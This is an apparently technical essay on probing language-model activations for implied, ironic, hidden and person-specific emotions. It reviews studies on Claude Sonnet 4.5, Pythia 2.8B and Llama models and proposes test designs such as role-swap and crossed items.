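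The probes' directions had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4, perhaps partly because each probe was confined to the 64 main directions of variation in its own collection. On a single collection, the difference-of-means probe and the trained classifiers had a top-20% overlap of around 0.25, meaning they shared about 40% of their top passages. Changing the collection therefore reduced agreement only somewhat more than changing the fitting method did.

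The top-ranked passages suggest what the probes had learned. On the Reddit collection, the difference-of-means direction from Reddit gave its highest scores to long arguments organised around a series of questions. The direction from Twitter gave its highest scores to short, abrupt questions, and its second-ranked passage was a string of genuine requests for clarification about a dispute over visitation rights. Yao and colleagues conclude that rhetorical questions don't have a single direction, and that different probes emphasise different cues. They also found that the top 1% of passages averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter one. These lengths fit their explanation, but each average covers ten passages at most.

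Likewise, if a probe for ironic emotion is trained on sarcastic tweets and transfers to sarcastic reviews with an AUROC of 0.75, it may have learned to detect exaggerated enthusiasm, which is common in both. Researchers should check which items the probe scores highest and whether a probe trained on the reviews ranks them similarly. A rhetorical-question probe can't replace an emotion probe. "Who would ever agree with this?" and "Isn't she wonderful?" can both be rhetorical, but the first expresses disapproval and the second admiration.

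### A probe for hidden emotion

People also use positive words to conceal a negative feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents a character's emotion continuously, even while the character is talking about something else. They generated dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotional state, and varied how that state related to what the character then said. From the activations on the character's turns, they trained a single logistic-regression probe to choose among 15 emotions. On the 10% of dialogues that they held out, its accuracy was:

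| Relation between emotion and dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| The character hides it | 0.760 |
| The conversation is about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| The character writes a story | 0.760 |
| The character discusses other people | 0.826 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067, so even the result for neutral topics is nearly six times chance. Oddly, accuracy was lower for natural expression than for three of the other four conditions. Natural expression should have been the easiest if the probe detected emotion from how people show it.

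The preamble may explain part of this. Sofroniew and colleagues print a similar set of dialogues in which the preamble says that the character is "desperate". If the model processes such a preamble before the dialogue, attention can copy the emotion into the character's turns, and the probe can find it there even if the model has inferred nothing from the conversation. Removing the preamble at test time would show how much the probe depends on it. A language model wrote all the dialogues, so each condition may also have quirks that reveal the emotion.

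Sofroniew and colleagues were also cautious, and ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. Its scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had overfitted to peculiarities of the generated dialogues. They suggest that if Claude does keep a lasting record of a character's emotion, the record may be nonlinear, or it may consist of information that attention retrieves only when needed.

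The accuracy of 0.760 is therefore weak evidence that a linear probe can detect hidden feelings. A high score on held-out items from the same generator was not enough to show this, so an irony probe trained on generated sarcasm should also have to pass a test on natural text.

### Vectors for deflected emotion

A related experiment in the appendix had clearer results. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but displays another. In one, Cameron has been passed over for promotion and is desperate because of medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. The researchers paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, which gave 210 pairs with 100 dialogues each.

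They built a vector for each hidden emotion by the same recipe as their story vectors, but averaged over the speaker's turns. The balanced pairing is useful, as a simple additive model shows. Suppose that hidden emotion $i$ adds a vector $\mathbf{t}_i$, displayed emotion $j$ adds $\mathbf{f}_j$, and the 15 vectors $\mathbf{f}_j$ average to zero. Before the neutral components are removed, the vector for hidden emotion $i$ is then

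$$\mathbf{v}_i=\mathbf{t}_i-\bar{\mathbf{t}}-\tfrac{1}{14}\mathbf{f}_i .$$

The displayed emotions nearly cancel, because speakers hide anger behind each of the other emotions equally often. Only a small, reversed trace of displayed anger remains. Anything that all the dialogues share also cancels, including any general sign that a speaker is hiding something.

In natural documents, these vectors usually activated on emotions that the context implied but the speaker did not express. The anger vector activated when people said "I am not angry" or "it's okay" but might well have been angry. The desperation vector activated when a character brushed off a question by saying it was just family stuff. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call them emotion deflection vectors. The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret, possibly because people less often have a reason to hide joy.

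This complicates the earlier finding that an emotion's ordinary vector falls to near zero when a user denies feeling it. A low anger score on "I am not angry" doesn't show that the model represents a calm speaker, because another direction may register that anger would be expected. The two kinds of vector have very low cosine similarity, so the ordinary anger vector can easily miss what the deflection vector detects.

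Steering produced a similar contrast. In one prompt, David is grieving for his grandmother and Alice offers to help. Without steering, he said he felt lost. Steering towards deflected sadness made him say he was fine and needed to be alone, while steering away from ordinary sadness made him say he was glad and excited. The published examples for fear and desperation also contain denials. In the anger example, however, David said he was hurt, which is closer to substituting one emotion for another than to denying that he was upset.

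For negative emotions, the deflection vectors also made the model more likely to produce words for the hidden emotion. This can fit with denial, since people often name a feeling in order to deny it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards deflected desperation, David said twice that he was not desperate.

The researchers next checked whether the deflection vectors merely represented the displayed emotions. The anger-deflection vector was relatively similar to the ordinary vectors for "docile" and "hurt". They then removed from each deflection vector the main components of the ordinary emotion vectors, which account for 99% of the variance among those vectors. Each deflection vector kept about 80% of its length, so about 64% of its squared length lay outside the space of ordinary emotions. The remainder still responded to unexpressed feelings.

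Prompts addressed to Claude gave mixed results. When users complained about Claude's work, it replied calmly, and the anger-deflection score rose during the reply while the ordinary anger score did not. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbour beating his children, Claude didn't suppress its negative response and the deflection score stayed low. But the deflection vectors also responded to some strongly positive prompts, which Sofroniew and colleagues can't explain. They suggest that some confound may remain. They interpret the vectors as representing the deflection of a plausible emotion, which doesn't require Claude to have a hidden feeling.

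### Why irony is different from concealment

Ironic praise and concealed feeling both involve words that conflict with the speaker's feelings, but only the ironist wants the listener to notice the conflict. Nora's irony works if Sam realises that she doesn't mean her praise, while Cameron needs the coworker to believe the show of calm.

With irony, Sam and the reader should both conclude that Nora is annoyed. With concealment, the reader may know from the narration how Cameron feels, but the coworker should not. Raters therefore need to judge the speaker's real feeling separately from what the hearer believes it to be.

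It may also affect the scores themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that their ordinary vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text that comes next. Sam may apologise or defend himself after ironic praise, but just thank Nora if she hides her annoyance. So the ordinary anger score could reasonably be higher in the ironic version, even if the model represents Nora as equally angry in both.

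Adding a concealment version to the boiler items would make it possible to compare the two directly: "Sam had broken the boiler. Nora knew he had broken it, but did not want him to see that she minded." If the deflection vectors work as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, the two kinds of anger vector should respond as follows:

| Nora's praise | Ordinary anger vector | Anger-deflection vector |
|---|---|---|
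| ironic | high | low |
| concealing | low | high |
| sincere but mistaken | low | low |

If the deflection score were also high for ironic praise, the vector would be responding more generally to angry people who say pleasant things. If the score were high even when Nora is mistaken, the broken boiler and the praise would be enough to produce a high score without any anger from her.

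## One event, opposite feelings in two people

Nora and Sam can react differently to the same remark about the boiler, but an event can also cause opposite feelings in two people when neither of them speaks. "Anna's promotion ended Ben's hopes" implies that Anna is pleased and Ben is disappointed, so the sentence has no single correct emotion. Researchers can't tell whether a high or low probe score is a mistake until they specify whose emotion they are testing for.

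It is still possible to calculate one score for the sentence, by averaging over its tokens or reading the score at the full stop. Suppose this score is a weighted mix of the two people's feelings, with weight $w$ on Anna and $1-w$ on Ben. The person who gets the promotion contributes $g$, and the person who misses out contributes $-l$. The sentence then scores $wg-(1-w)l$ if Anna gets the promotion and $(1-w)g-wl$ if the names are the other way round. The difference is

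$$(2w-1)(g+l).$$

If the two people have equal weight, the difference is zero, even though the model in this example represents both feelings correctly. With $g=2$ and $l=1$, both sentences score 0.5, a mildly positive value that matches neither person's feelings. A sentence-level score therefore depends on both how much weight each person gets and whether the model correctly represents who is happy.

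Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion scores in eight prompts where the user's feeling should differ from the tone of Claude's reply. In one, the user has just lost a job after fifteen years. The scores at the end of the user's message were almost uncorrelated with those at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11), so averaging over the two tokens would describe neither the user nor the reply.

### What a single label costs

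Wegge, Troiano and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction*, measured how much worse a classifier does when it gives everyone in a text the same emotions. They used x-enVENT, a collection of 720 short descriptions of events. Most came from people who had completed a sentence of the form "I felt ... when ..." for a given emotion. Four annotators labelled each person in each text separately, including the writer, which gave 1,329 experiencers. In one text about dog mess in the street, the labels are anger and disgust for the writer and "no emotion" for the dogs' owners.

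They trained two versions of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on 612 of the texts. In one version, markers around a person showed whose emotions the model had to predict. The other version had no markers and learned the combined labels of everyone in the text, so it gave every person the same answer. On the remaining 108 texts, the version with markers averaged an F1 score of 60 out of 100, against 51 without them. The markers helped most with "no emotion" (20 points) and anger (14), but raised the score for fear by only 3.

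Wegge and colleagues suggest that people in the same text often share joy, fear and disgust, so knowing the experiencer helps less with these emotions. Their counts support this for joy. This category, which includes pride and contentment, has 265 experiencers in 181 texts, or about 1.5 per text, compared with 1.2 for shame and guilt.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the version without markers, because it learned everyone's labels together and so was bound to predict too many emotions for each person. A classifier that gave everyone the writer's emotions might have done better. The result also comes from trained classifiers, so it shows that the task requires knowing whose emotions to predict, but it doesn't show how a language model's activations represent different people.

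### A role-swap pair and its expected scores

A role-swap pair keeps the words the same and exchanges the people's fates:

1. The firm promoted Anna instead of Ben. On Monday, Anna took the bus and Ben took the tram.
2. The firm promoted Ben instead of Anna. On Monday, Anna took the bus and Ben took the tram.

The second sentence is the same in both versions and has little emotional content, so the researcher can read each person's score at the second mention of the name, as with Ben in the final. On a sentiment direction, with scores measured from a neutral control, one would expect:

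| | Second "Anna" | Second "Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna gets the promotion | positive | negative |
| Ben gets the promotion | negative | positive |

Write $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the scores at the second "Anna" and "Ben" in version 1, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ for those in version 2. Two combinations summarise the result:

$$F=\tfrac12\left[(a_1-a_2)+(b_2-b_1)\right],\qquad G=\tfrac12\left[(a_1-a_2)-(b_2-b_1)\right].$$

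$F$ is the average rise in the score at a name when that person gets the promotion instead of the other. $G$ shows whether the scores at both names move together. If each score is 1 or −1, there are three simple cases:

| What the probe tracks | $F$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| the feelings of the person just named | 2 | 0 |
| Anna's feelings, at both names | 0 | 2 |
| the general tone of the passage | 0 | 0 |

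As with the earlier name swaps, an average of static word vectors can't distinguish the versions, but a model could get a positive $F$ through a shortcut, such as scoring whichever name follows "promoted" as happy. Some pairs should therefore use "The firm passed over Anna for Ben", where the person named right after the verb is the disappointed one. A probe that depended on the shortcut would have a positive $F$ for "promoted" and a negative $F$ for "passed over", so the researcher should report $F$ separately for each verb.

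The order of the second mentions also matters. When the model reaches "Ben took the tram", it has just processed Anna's name again, so her emotion may still affect the score. Ben should come first in half of the pairs.

### Mood stories in Pythia 2.8B

Tigges and colleagues ran an early experiment using "mood stories", in which two characters have opposite feelings about the same event. In each story, one character loves parties and joins them whenever possible, while another hates parties and avoids them. Both receive an invitation to a grand gala. The story ends with a phrase like "John feels very", which the model has to continue. The researchers measured the gap between the model's logits (the raw values from which it calculates each token's probability) for "excited" and "nervous". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model they found that could do the task.

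The attention heads with the largest effect on the answer attended mostly to the second "John" and to "feels". Attention from those two tokens went mainly to the comma after John's preference, as in "John hates parties,". The model seems to collect the preference at the comma and copy it to John's name when the story returns to him. This supports measuring a person's score at a second mention of the name.

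To measure how much the comma contributes, Tigges and colleagues patched in activations from a story with the preferences swapped. They changed only the vectors that attention copies from the chosen tokens, and kept the attention patterns fixed so that attention couldn't shift to other tokens.

| What they exchanged | Change in the gap between "excited" and "nervous" |
|---|---|
| Whole preference phrases, including the commas | −75% |
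| The words before the commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words before them. Tigges and colleagues don't define the percentage for this experiment, but in their film-review experiment a 75% drop came with a reversed verdict on 97% of prompts. So 100% probably means a complete reversal and 50% means that the model favours neither answer. If so, exchanging the whole phrases reversed the average answer, while exchanging only the words or only the commas weakened it. The second half of each sentence also gives the preference ("and avoids them"), which may be why exchanging even the whole phrases fell short of 100%.

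In another version, each preference ended with a full stop, followed by irrelevant text about the character's hat. The table gives the effect of patching the full stops divided by the effect of patching the words before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the words. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on these summaries as the distance grows. But they report only the ratios, which could rise because the full stops have a stronger effect, the words have a weaker one, or both.

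The experiment shows that the model can keep two people's preferences apart and retrieve the right one. It doesn't show that the model works out how the gala affects each person. To answer correctly, it only has to find out whether "loves" or "hates" goes with the name, and it could ignore the invitation. Adding a version in which the hosts cancel the gala would test this:

| | The gala goes ahead | The hosts cancel the gala |
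|---|---|---|
| John loves parties | excited | disappointed |
| John hates parties | nervous | relieved |

A model that retrieved only the preference would get the left column right and the right column wrong. Let $s$ be John's score on a sentiment direction, and calculate

$$J=\tfrac12\left[s(\text{loves, on})+s(\text{hates, off})-s(\text{loves, off})-s(\text{hates, on})\right].$$

If the preference and the event each add a fixed amount to the score, $J$ is zero, however large those amounts are. $J$ is positive if the cancellation lowers the score more for someone who loves parties than for someone who hates them. The original stories cover only the left column, so they aren't enough to calculate $J$.

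The patching results also don't show whether a sentiment probe would work at John's name. The patching moved whole vectors, not just their components along the sentiment direction, so the preference may have been stored along other directions.

### Retrieving an emotion that the text names

Sofroniew and colleagues applied emotion vectors to a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 16 scenarios that describe one person feeling one emotion and another person feeling a different one. A further statement refers to both people again.

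At the emotion words, the score for the matching emotion was high from the early layers onward. The second mentions are more informative because a pronoun like "her" has no emotional meaning of its own. When "her" referred back to a calm friend, for example, the score for "calm" was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model must have copied the information from earlier in the text.

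Copying the most recent emotion word would not produce the right score for both people. However, a model could match the first emotion to whichever person is mentioned again first, and the second emotion to the other person. This shortcut works if the follow-up statement always refers to the people in their original order. Reversing the order in half of the scenarios would rule it out.

A more important limitation is that the text names both emotions, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from a shared event. It only has to link each emotion to a person (binding) and retrieve it when that person comes up again. The word "calm" also matches the friend's actual feeling, so a probe that tracks only word polarity could pass if the model copies the word's associations to "her". The scenarios are therefore good evidence for binding and retrieval, but they can't distinguish a probe that tracks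 word polarity from one that tracks implied emotion.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

Even if the score for Anna's emotion is low at Ben's name, the model may represent her emotion there along another direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found such directions in conversations. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. For every emotion, they built four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

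The vector for the human's anger on the human's turns was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the anger of whoever was not speaking were also very similar to each other. But the vectors for the current speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly orthogonal. The same was true of the other emotions.

The result hardly changed when the dialogues were between "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of the user and the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these vectors are not tied to either role, and that the model distinguishes the person speaking from the other person. Their story vectors were closer to the present-speaker set than to the other-speaker set.

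If Anna is happy and Ben is speaking, the ordinary happiness score may be near zero because Ben is unhappy, even though the other-speaker vector still registers Anna's happiness. A researcher who used only the ordinary vector might wrongly conclude from the low score that the model no longer represented her happiness.

The other-speaker vectors are not pure measures of the other person's emotion, however. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's reply to "Hi, Claude" with the vector for an angry other speaker, it apologised. With the vector for a frightened one, it offered reassurance. The present-speaker vectors closest to each other-speaker vector also often look like reactions:

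| Other speaker's emotion | Closest present-speaker emotions (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|
| angry | sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| nervous | impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| afraid | valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
| happy | astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |

A score for the other person's anger might therefore rise partly because the speaker is about to apologise. The similarities are modest, and those for "happy" are hard to explain as a typical reaction to a happy person. The similarities may also come partly from how the dialogues were generated. The random pairing should prevent each speaker's emotion from predicting the other's, but Sofroniew and colleagues note that the model may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a plausible pair. If it wrote apologetic replies to angry people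 even when it was told to write something else, the vector for the other person's anger would include the apology.

It is also unclear how far the distinction applies to stories in which nobody speaks, like the one about the promotion. Scoring both names with both sets of vectors could test this. If the distinction applies, the other-person vector for happiness should score high at "Ben" when Anna gets the promotion.

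### Emotions that follow from the event

Role-swap items would add a step that the earlier tests leave out or don't require:

| Test | What the text states | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mood stories (Tigges and colleagues) | each person's preference and a shared invitation | retrieve the right preference |
| Person-specific scenarios (Sofroniew and colleagues) | each person's emotion | retrieve the right emotion |
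| Role swaps with unnamed emotions | one event and each person's part in it | work out how the event affects each person and link the result to the right name |

The description of the promotion has no emotion words for Anna or Ben, so the model has to use their roles in the event to give them opposite scores. Tak and colleagues, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, identified linear representations of characters' inferred emotions, which gives some reason to expect that this is possible.

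Each pair should have a control that names the emotions, such as "Anna was happy but Ben was sad", followed by the same sentence about the bus and the tram. If $F$ is large in the control but near zero for the promotion, the probe can detect an emotion at the right person's name, and the difficulty is probably in inferring the emotion from the event.

Some items should involve two different negative emotions. According to Wegge and colleagues, common pairs in x-enVENT include guilt with anger and shame with anger. For example, "Ben borrowed Anna's bike and lost it" suggests that Ben feels guilty and Anna is angry, and swapping the names swaps the emotions. A sentiment direction may give both people similar negative scores, so these items require separate vectors for guilt and anger. The items also test whether a probe can do more than distinguish winners from losers.

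Responsibility is useful for writing such items because it often differs between people in the same event. In x-enVENT, annotators rated how responsible each person was for what happened. Marking the experiencer raised the correlation between the classifier's predictions and these ratings from 0.31 to 0.68, the largest improvement among the 22 judgments that Wegge and colleagues tested.

Existing collections can supply realistic events, but some labels record the emotion readers infer and others record the emotion the writer reported. The x-enVENT labels come from readers, so they fit the definition of implied emotion. A larger collection, crowd-enVENT, has 6,600 descriptions. *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals* (2025) explains that the people who had lived through the events labelled these descriptions. Readers sometimes disagree with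 the writers. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis* (2023) gives the example of someone who arranged an aunt's funeral. Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer felt proud. A probe that scored this description as sad would match the implied emotion but be wrong by the writer's label.

Most texts in x-enVENT are also in the first person, so a researcher would have to rewrite them with two named people before swapping the roles. New raters should then judge each person's emotions in both versions, because in some events the two people's feelings are less opposed than the item writer expects. For instance, if Anna and Ben are close friends, Anna may feel guilty about her promotion, and a lower happiness score at her name could be correct.

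## The layers and tokens where implied emotion overtakes the words

Anna's happiness might raise the score at her own name but not at Ben's, and in the lowest layers it might raise the score at neither. The implied effect $E$, the word effect $L$ and the overtaking layer $\ell^{*}$ therefore all depend on the token. One token in a sentence may have an overtaking layer while the next has none, and word order can be enough to tell which is which without running the model.

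### Which cue comes first

Someone whose car has broken down can say "Great, the car is dead" or "The car is dead. Great." Suppose a researcher writes four versions of each, using either "Great" or "Awful" and either "dead" or "fixed". In the first order, the text through "Great" is the same whether the car is dead or fixed. Because attention is causal, the activations at "Great" are also the same in every layer, so $E$ is exactly zero there regardless of model size or probe quality. Only later tokens can reflect the irony. In the second order, "Great" follows the bad news, so its activation can reflect the irony.

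| Token | "Great, the car is dead." | "The car is dead. Great." |
|---|---|---|
| "Great" | $E$ is zero in every layer | $L$ is large from the lowest layer, and $E$ can grow |
| "dead" | $E$ is large from the lowest layer, and $L$ can grow | $L$ is zero in every layer |
| final full stop | both effects arrive through attention | both effects arrive through attention |

Reading the score at "dead" makes the test too easy. The word is negative by itself, so $E$ exceeds $L$ almost immediately, even if the model never connects the breakdown with the praise. Reading it at "Great" in the second order makes the test much harder, because the implied emotion has to outweigh the polarity of "Great" itself. The final full stop is a fairer place to read the score, but the most recent cue may still have an advantage there, so a test set should contain both orders, with separate results for each.

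Summary tokens are also less useful when an important cue comes after them. In "Great, the car is dead", the comma comes before the bad news, so it can summarise only the praise.

### Two prompts traced through Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tracked emotion scores across Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers and the tokens of two prompts, each with two versions. In one prompt, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The rest of the prompt is the same in both versions. The couple are throwing a big anniversary party with friends and live music, and the user asks what to do. In the other, the cheerful user from the Tylenol prompt has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg.

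| Where | Marriage prompt, "happy" score | Tylenol prompt, "terrified" score |
|---|---|---|
| the changed word or digit | largest difference in early layers | no clear difference in early layers |
| the text after it | little difference in early layers, but a lasting one in late layers | a difference that grows in late layers |
| the colon after "Assistant" | much higher for the good marriage | much higher for the larger dose, in late layers |

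The late layers thus keep a trace of the marriage while the model processes cheerful words about a party. The strength of this trace is less clear. The study's text calls the difference substantial, but the graph's caption says it peaks at "throwing", soon after the changed word, and then persists at low levels.

The marriage prompt is also weak evidence about implied emotion, because "hard" is a negative word and "good" is a positive one. Attention could copy the negative sentiment of "hard" to the later tokens without the model inferring anything about the couple. A better pair would avoid emotionally loaded words, for instance by having the couple move into "separate" flats or "the same" flat. The prompt also has no version with a gloomy event, such as clearing out a flooded cellar, so nobody can calculate how much the party words contribute.

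Copied polarity can't explain the Tylenol result, because the digits 1 and 8 have almost no polarity to copy. The digit also comes before "000mg of Tylenol", so only later tokens, where the model has processed the unit and the drug, can reflect the danger of the dose.

But the rising score reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the user's feelings. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the method behind these vectors can't distinguish representations of emotions from representations of situations that tend to accompany them. The user's implied emotion is happiness in both versions, so a probe for the user's feelings should barely respond to the dose, and the large late response would count against it.

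Sofroniew and colleagues describe a general shift from "sensory" representations in the early-middle layers, which concern the current phrase, to "action" representations in the middle-late layers, which concern upcoming text. Most of their results use a layer about two thirds of the way up, which is in the later group. A score there that contradicts the words may therefore reflect a better understanding of the passage or preparation for the next sentence.

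### The colon before the reply

This ambiguity matters most at the final colon. Sofroniew and colleagues took the eight prompts in which the user's feeling should differ from the tone of the reply, let Claude write 20 tokens in response to each, and averaged the emotion scores over those tokens. The reply's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores at the colon and 0.59 with the scores at the full stop in the user's message. The colon scores therefore account for about 76% of the variance in the reply's scores, and the full-stop scores for about 35%.

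The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the colon, the last token before the reply, so a close relationship isn't surprising. The correlations also rest on only eight situations, no matter how many emotion scores each one supplies. The direction of the difference is still plausible, and the colon is a sensible place to look for signs of how a model will respond.

Emotion scores at the colon before Claude's reply are a poor measure of how the user feels. In one of the eight prompts, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended, and Claude's reply begins with concern. A high score for worry at the colon would match the reply even if the user was delighted with the investment. The "loving" score rose at the colon in all eight scenarios, including the one where the user complains that Claude has wasted their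 time, so treating it as a measure of the user's emotion would wrongly suggest that this user feels affectionate.

This could mislead a test that uses an ironic prompt. Suppose a user writes, "My boss gave me an extra week of night shifts. Lucky me." A low happiness score at the colon might mean that the model recognises the user's annoyance, or that it is preparing the sober answer it would give anyone with a week of night shifts. To measure the user's emotion, a researcher can read the score at the end of the user's message. The researcher could also use the vectors for the other speaker's emotion at the colon, although these partly reflect the reaction to that emotion.

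### Sentiment stored at commas

The experiment that erased sentiment at commas supports reading scores at punctuation within a text. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment component from the activations in every layer, either at all tokens or only at commas:

| What they removed | Accuracy lost | Fall in the gap between the logits for the two verdicts |
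|---|---|---|
| sentiment direction at all tokens | 38 points | 71% |
| sentiment direction at commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| everything specific to each comma, by substituting the average comma activation | 19 points | 17% |
| random directions at all tokens | under 1 point | under 1% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so only 50 of the original 100 points are above chance. Removing the direction everywhere eliminated $38/50=76\%$ of that margin, and removing it only at commas eliminated $18/50=36\%$. The commas therefore account for nearly half of the total effect on accuracy ($18/38=47\%$), but only a quarter of the effect on the logit gap ($18/71=25\%$). These shares can differ because accuracy changes only when a verdict flips, so a small shift in the logit gap can lower accuracy by many points if many reviews are borderline.

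Removing only the sentiment component of the comma activations did about as much damage as replacing the activations entirely. Most of what the commas contribute to the model's answer therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction, which is encouraging for reading probe scores there.

However, reviewers who like a film mostly use positive words, so the model may have stored only word polarity at the commas. Repeating the measurement on crossed items such as "Lena was not happy, so she went home" would test this, because the comma follows both the negation and the adjective. If $E$ exceeds $L$ at that comma, the model has stored more than the polarity of "happy". The ablation also covered all layers at once, so it can't show in which layers the commas acquire their sentiment.

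### Why studies disagree about depth

Several studies have measured the layer at which ordinary emotional text is easiest to classify, with results ranging from the first layer to three quarters of the way through the model.

Tak, Banayeeanzade et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used people's descriptions of events in their own lives from the crowd-enVENT collection. Di Palma, De Bellis et al. (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, used tweets and film reviews. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, assembled about 400,000 Reddit-style texts. A language model rewrote or invented some of these texts and also supplied the emotion labels.

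| Study | Texts | Activation used | Probe | Best layer for emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | personal events | last token of a prompt that asks for the emotion | linear | 10 of 16 (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Di Palma and colleagues | tweets | mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens | best of twelve classifiers | 1 of 16 (1B), 1 of 28 (3B), 0 of 32 (8B) |
| Di Palma and colleagues | tweets | last token | best of twelve classifiers | 7 of 16 (1B), 4 of 28 (3B), 4 of 32 (8B) |
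| Zhang and Zhong | Reddit-style texts | last token of the chat format | two-layer network | 14 of 28 (Llama 3.2 3B), 27 of 36 (Qwen3-4B) |

The models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Llama 3.2 1B and 3B each appear in two of the studies. The choice of token explains much of it. At layer 0, Di Palma and colleagues classified 87% of the tweets correctly in the 8B model by pooling the activations of all the tokens, including the words of the tweets. Zhang and Zhong were right 14% of the time at layer 0, which is chance for their seven categories, because they read the score at a token from the chat format. Before the first layer, that token has the same vector whatever the text says.

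Tak and colleagues found direct evidence of when the last token receives the emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last token first attends to emotionally important words in layer 9. Patching the output of the attention units at the last token transferred an emotion from one text to another only around layers 9 to 11. Before then, a probe at the last token can detect little, even if the earlier words represent the emotion well. The figure of 10 out of 16 therefore partly reflects when information about the emotion reaches the last token.

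The prompt can change the answer as well. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, set out to explain the conflict between the two earlier studies, using a linear probe on the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they obtained these accuracies on the collection of tweets that Di Palma and colleagues had used:

| Prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
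|---|---|---|---|---|
| tweet with no instruction | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| instruction to identify the emotion | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| longer instruction with the same intent | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Without an instruction, the early layers are slightly better than the late ones. With the short instruction, the late layers are much better. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that the model keeps the emotion available until the last layer if the next token depends on it, and otherwise replaces it with something more useful. With the longer instruction, the model was also told to give the emotion, yet the results look like those with no instruction, which complicates their explanation. Tak and colleagues report that the wording and format of their prompts made no difference, but all their prompts led directly to an emotion word as the answer.

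The layer at which accuracy peaks depends on the texts, even when everything else stays the same. With the short instruction, accuracy for crowd-enVENT first reached its maximum of 0.81 at layer 15, ten layers earlier than for the tweets. Tak and colleagues also analysed only texts for which the model and the writer agreed on the emotion. This makes sense for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it excludes the passages that the model misclassifies, which may well include contradictory items.

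Some of the reported peaks are barely higher than the results at other layers. Zhang and Zhong tested five depths, and in Llama 3.2 3B the accuracy was 0.776 halfway up, 0.770 three quarters of the way up and 0.767 at the top. In the 1B model, Di Palma and colleagues got the same accuracy on tweets (0.788) at layer 1 with one combination of pooling and classifier and at layer 10 with another. Their best result for film-review sentiment in the 8B model was 0.9605 at layer 3, followed by 0.9599 at layer 14, a difference of one review in a test set of 1,821.

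### What a more flexible probe can add

Zhang and Zhong's two-layer network can combine its inputs in ways that a direction can't, which matters for negation and irony. Suppose that a layer stores word polarity as $p$, which is 1 or −1, and separately stores whether to take the words at face value as $q$, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The implied emotion is the product $pq$. A linear score $\alpha p+\beta q$ gives the four versions the values

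$$s(\text{PP})=\alpha+\beta,\quad s(\text{PN})=\alpha-\beta,\quad s(\text{NP})=-\alpha-\beta,\quad s(\text{NN})=-\alpha+\beta,$$

and therefore

$$E=\tfrac12\left[(\alpha+\beta)+(-\alpha-\beta)-(\alpha-\beta)-(-\alpha+\beta)\right]=0 .$$

No choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ helps, because the layer doesn't yet contain the implied emotion as a direction. A two-layer network can learn to multiply $p$ by $q$, so it may succeed at this layer by combining them itself. This could make the implied emotion seem to overtake the words at an earlier layer than it does. A linear probe is better for locating the layer where the model has combined the two, although the model may use the information without ever storing the product along one direction.

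### Choosing a layer for contradictory items

The layer that classifies ordinary text best can be among the worst for contradictory items. Assume that the two effects add, that scores vary around their means with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, following a normal distribution, and that the classifier puts its threshold halfway. Its accuracies are then

$$\text{ordinary}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{E+L}{2\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{contradictory}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{E-L}{2\sigma}\right),$$

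where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Taking the invented effects from the worked example of the crossed design and setting $\sigma=1$ gives:

| | $L$ | $E$ | Ordinary items | Contradictory items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 3.6 | 0.5 | 98% | 6% |
| Late layer | 0.9 | 2.5 | 96% | 79% |

Choosing the early layer gains about 2 points on ordinary text and loses 73 on contradictory items, so the late layer is better overall only if contradictory items make up more than about 3% of the set.

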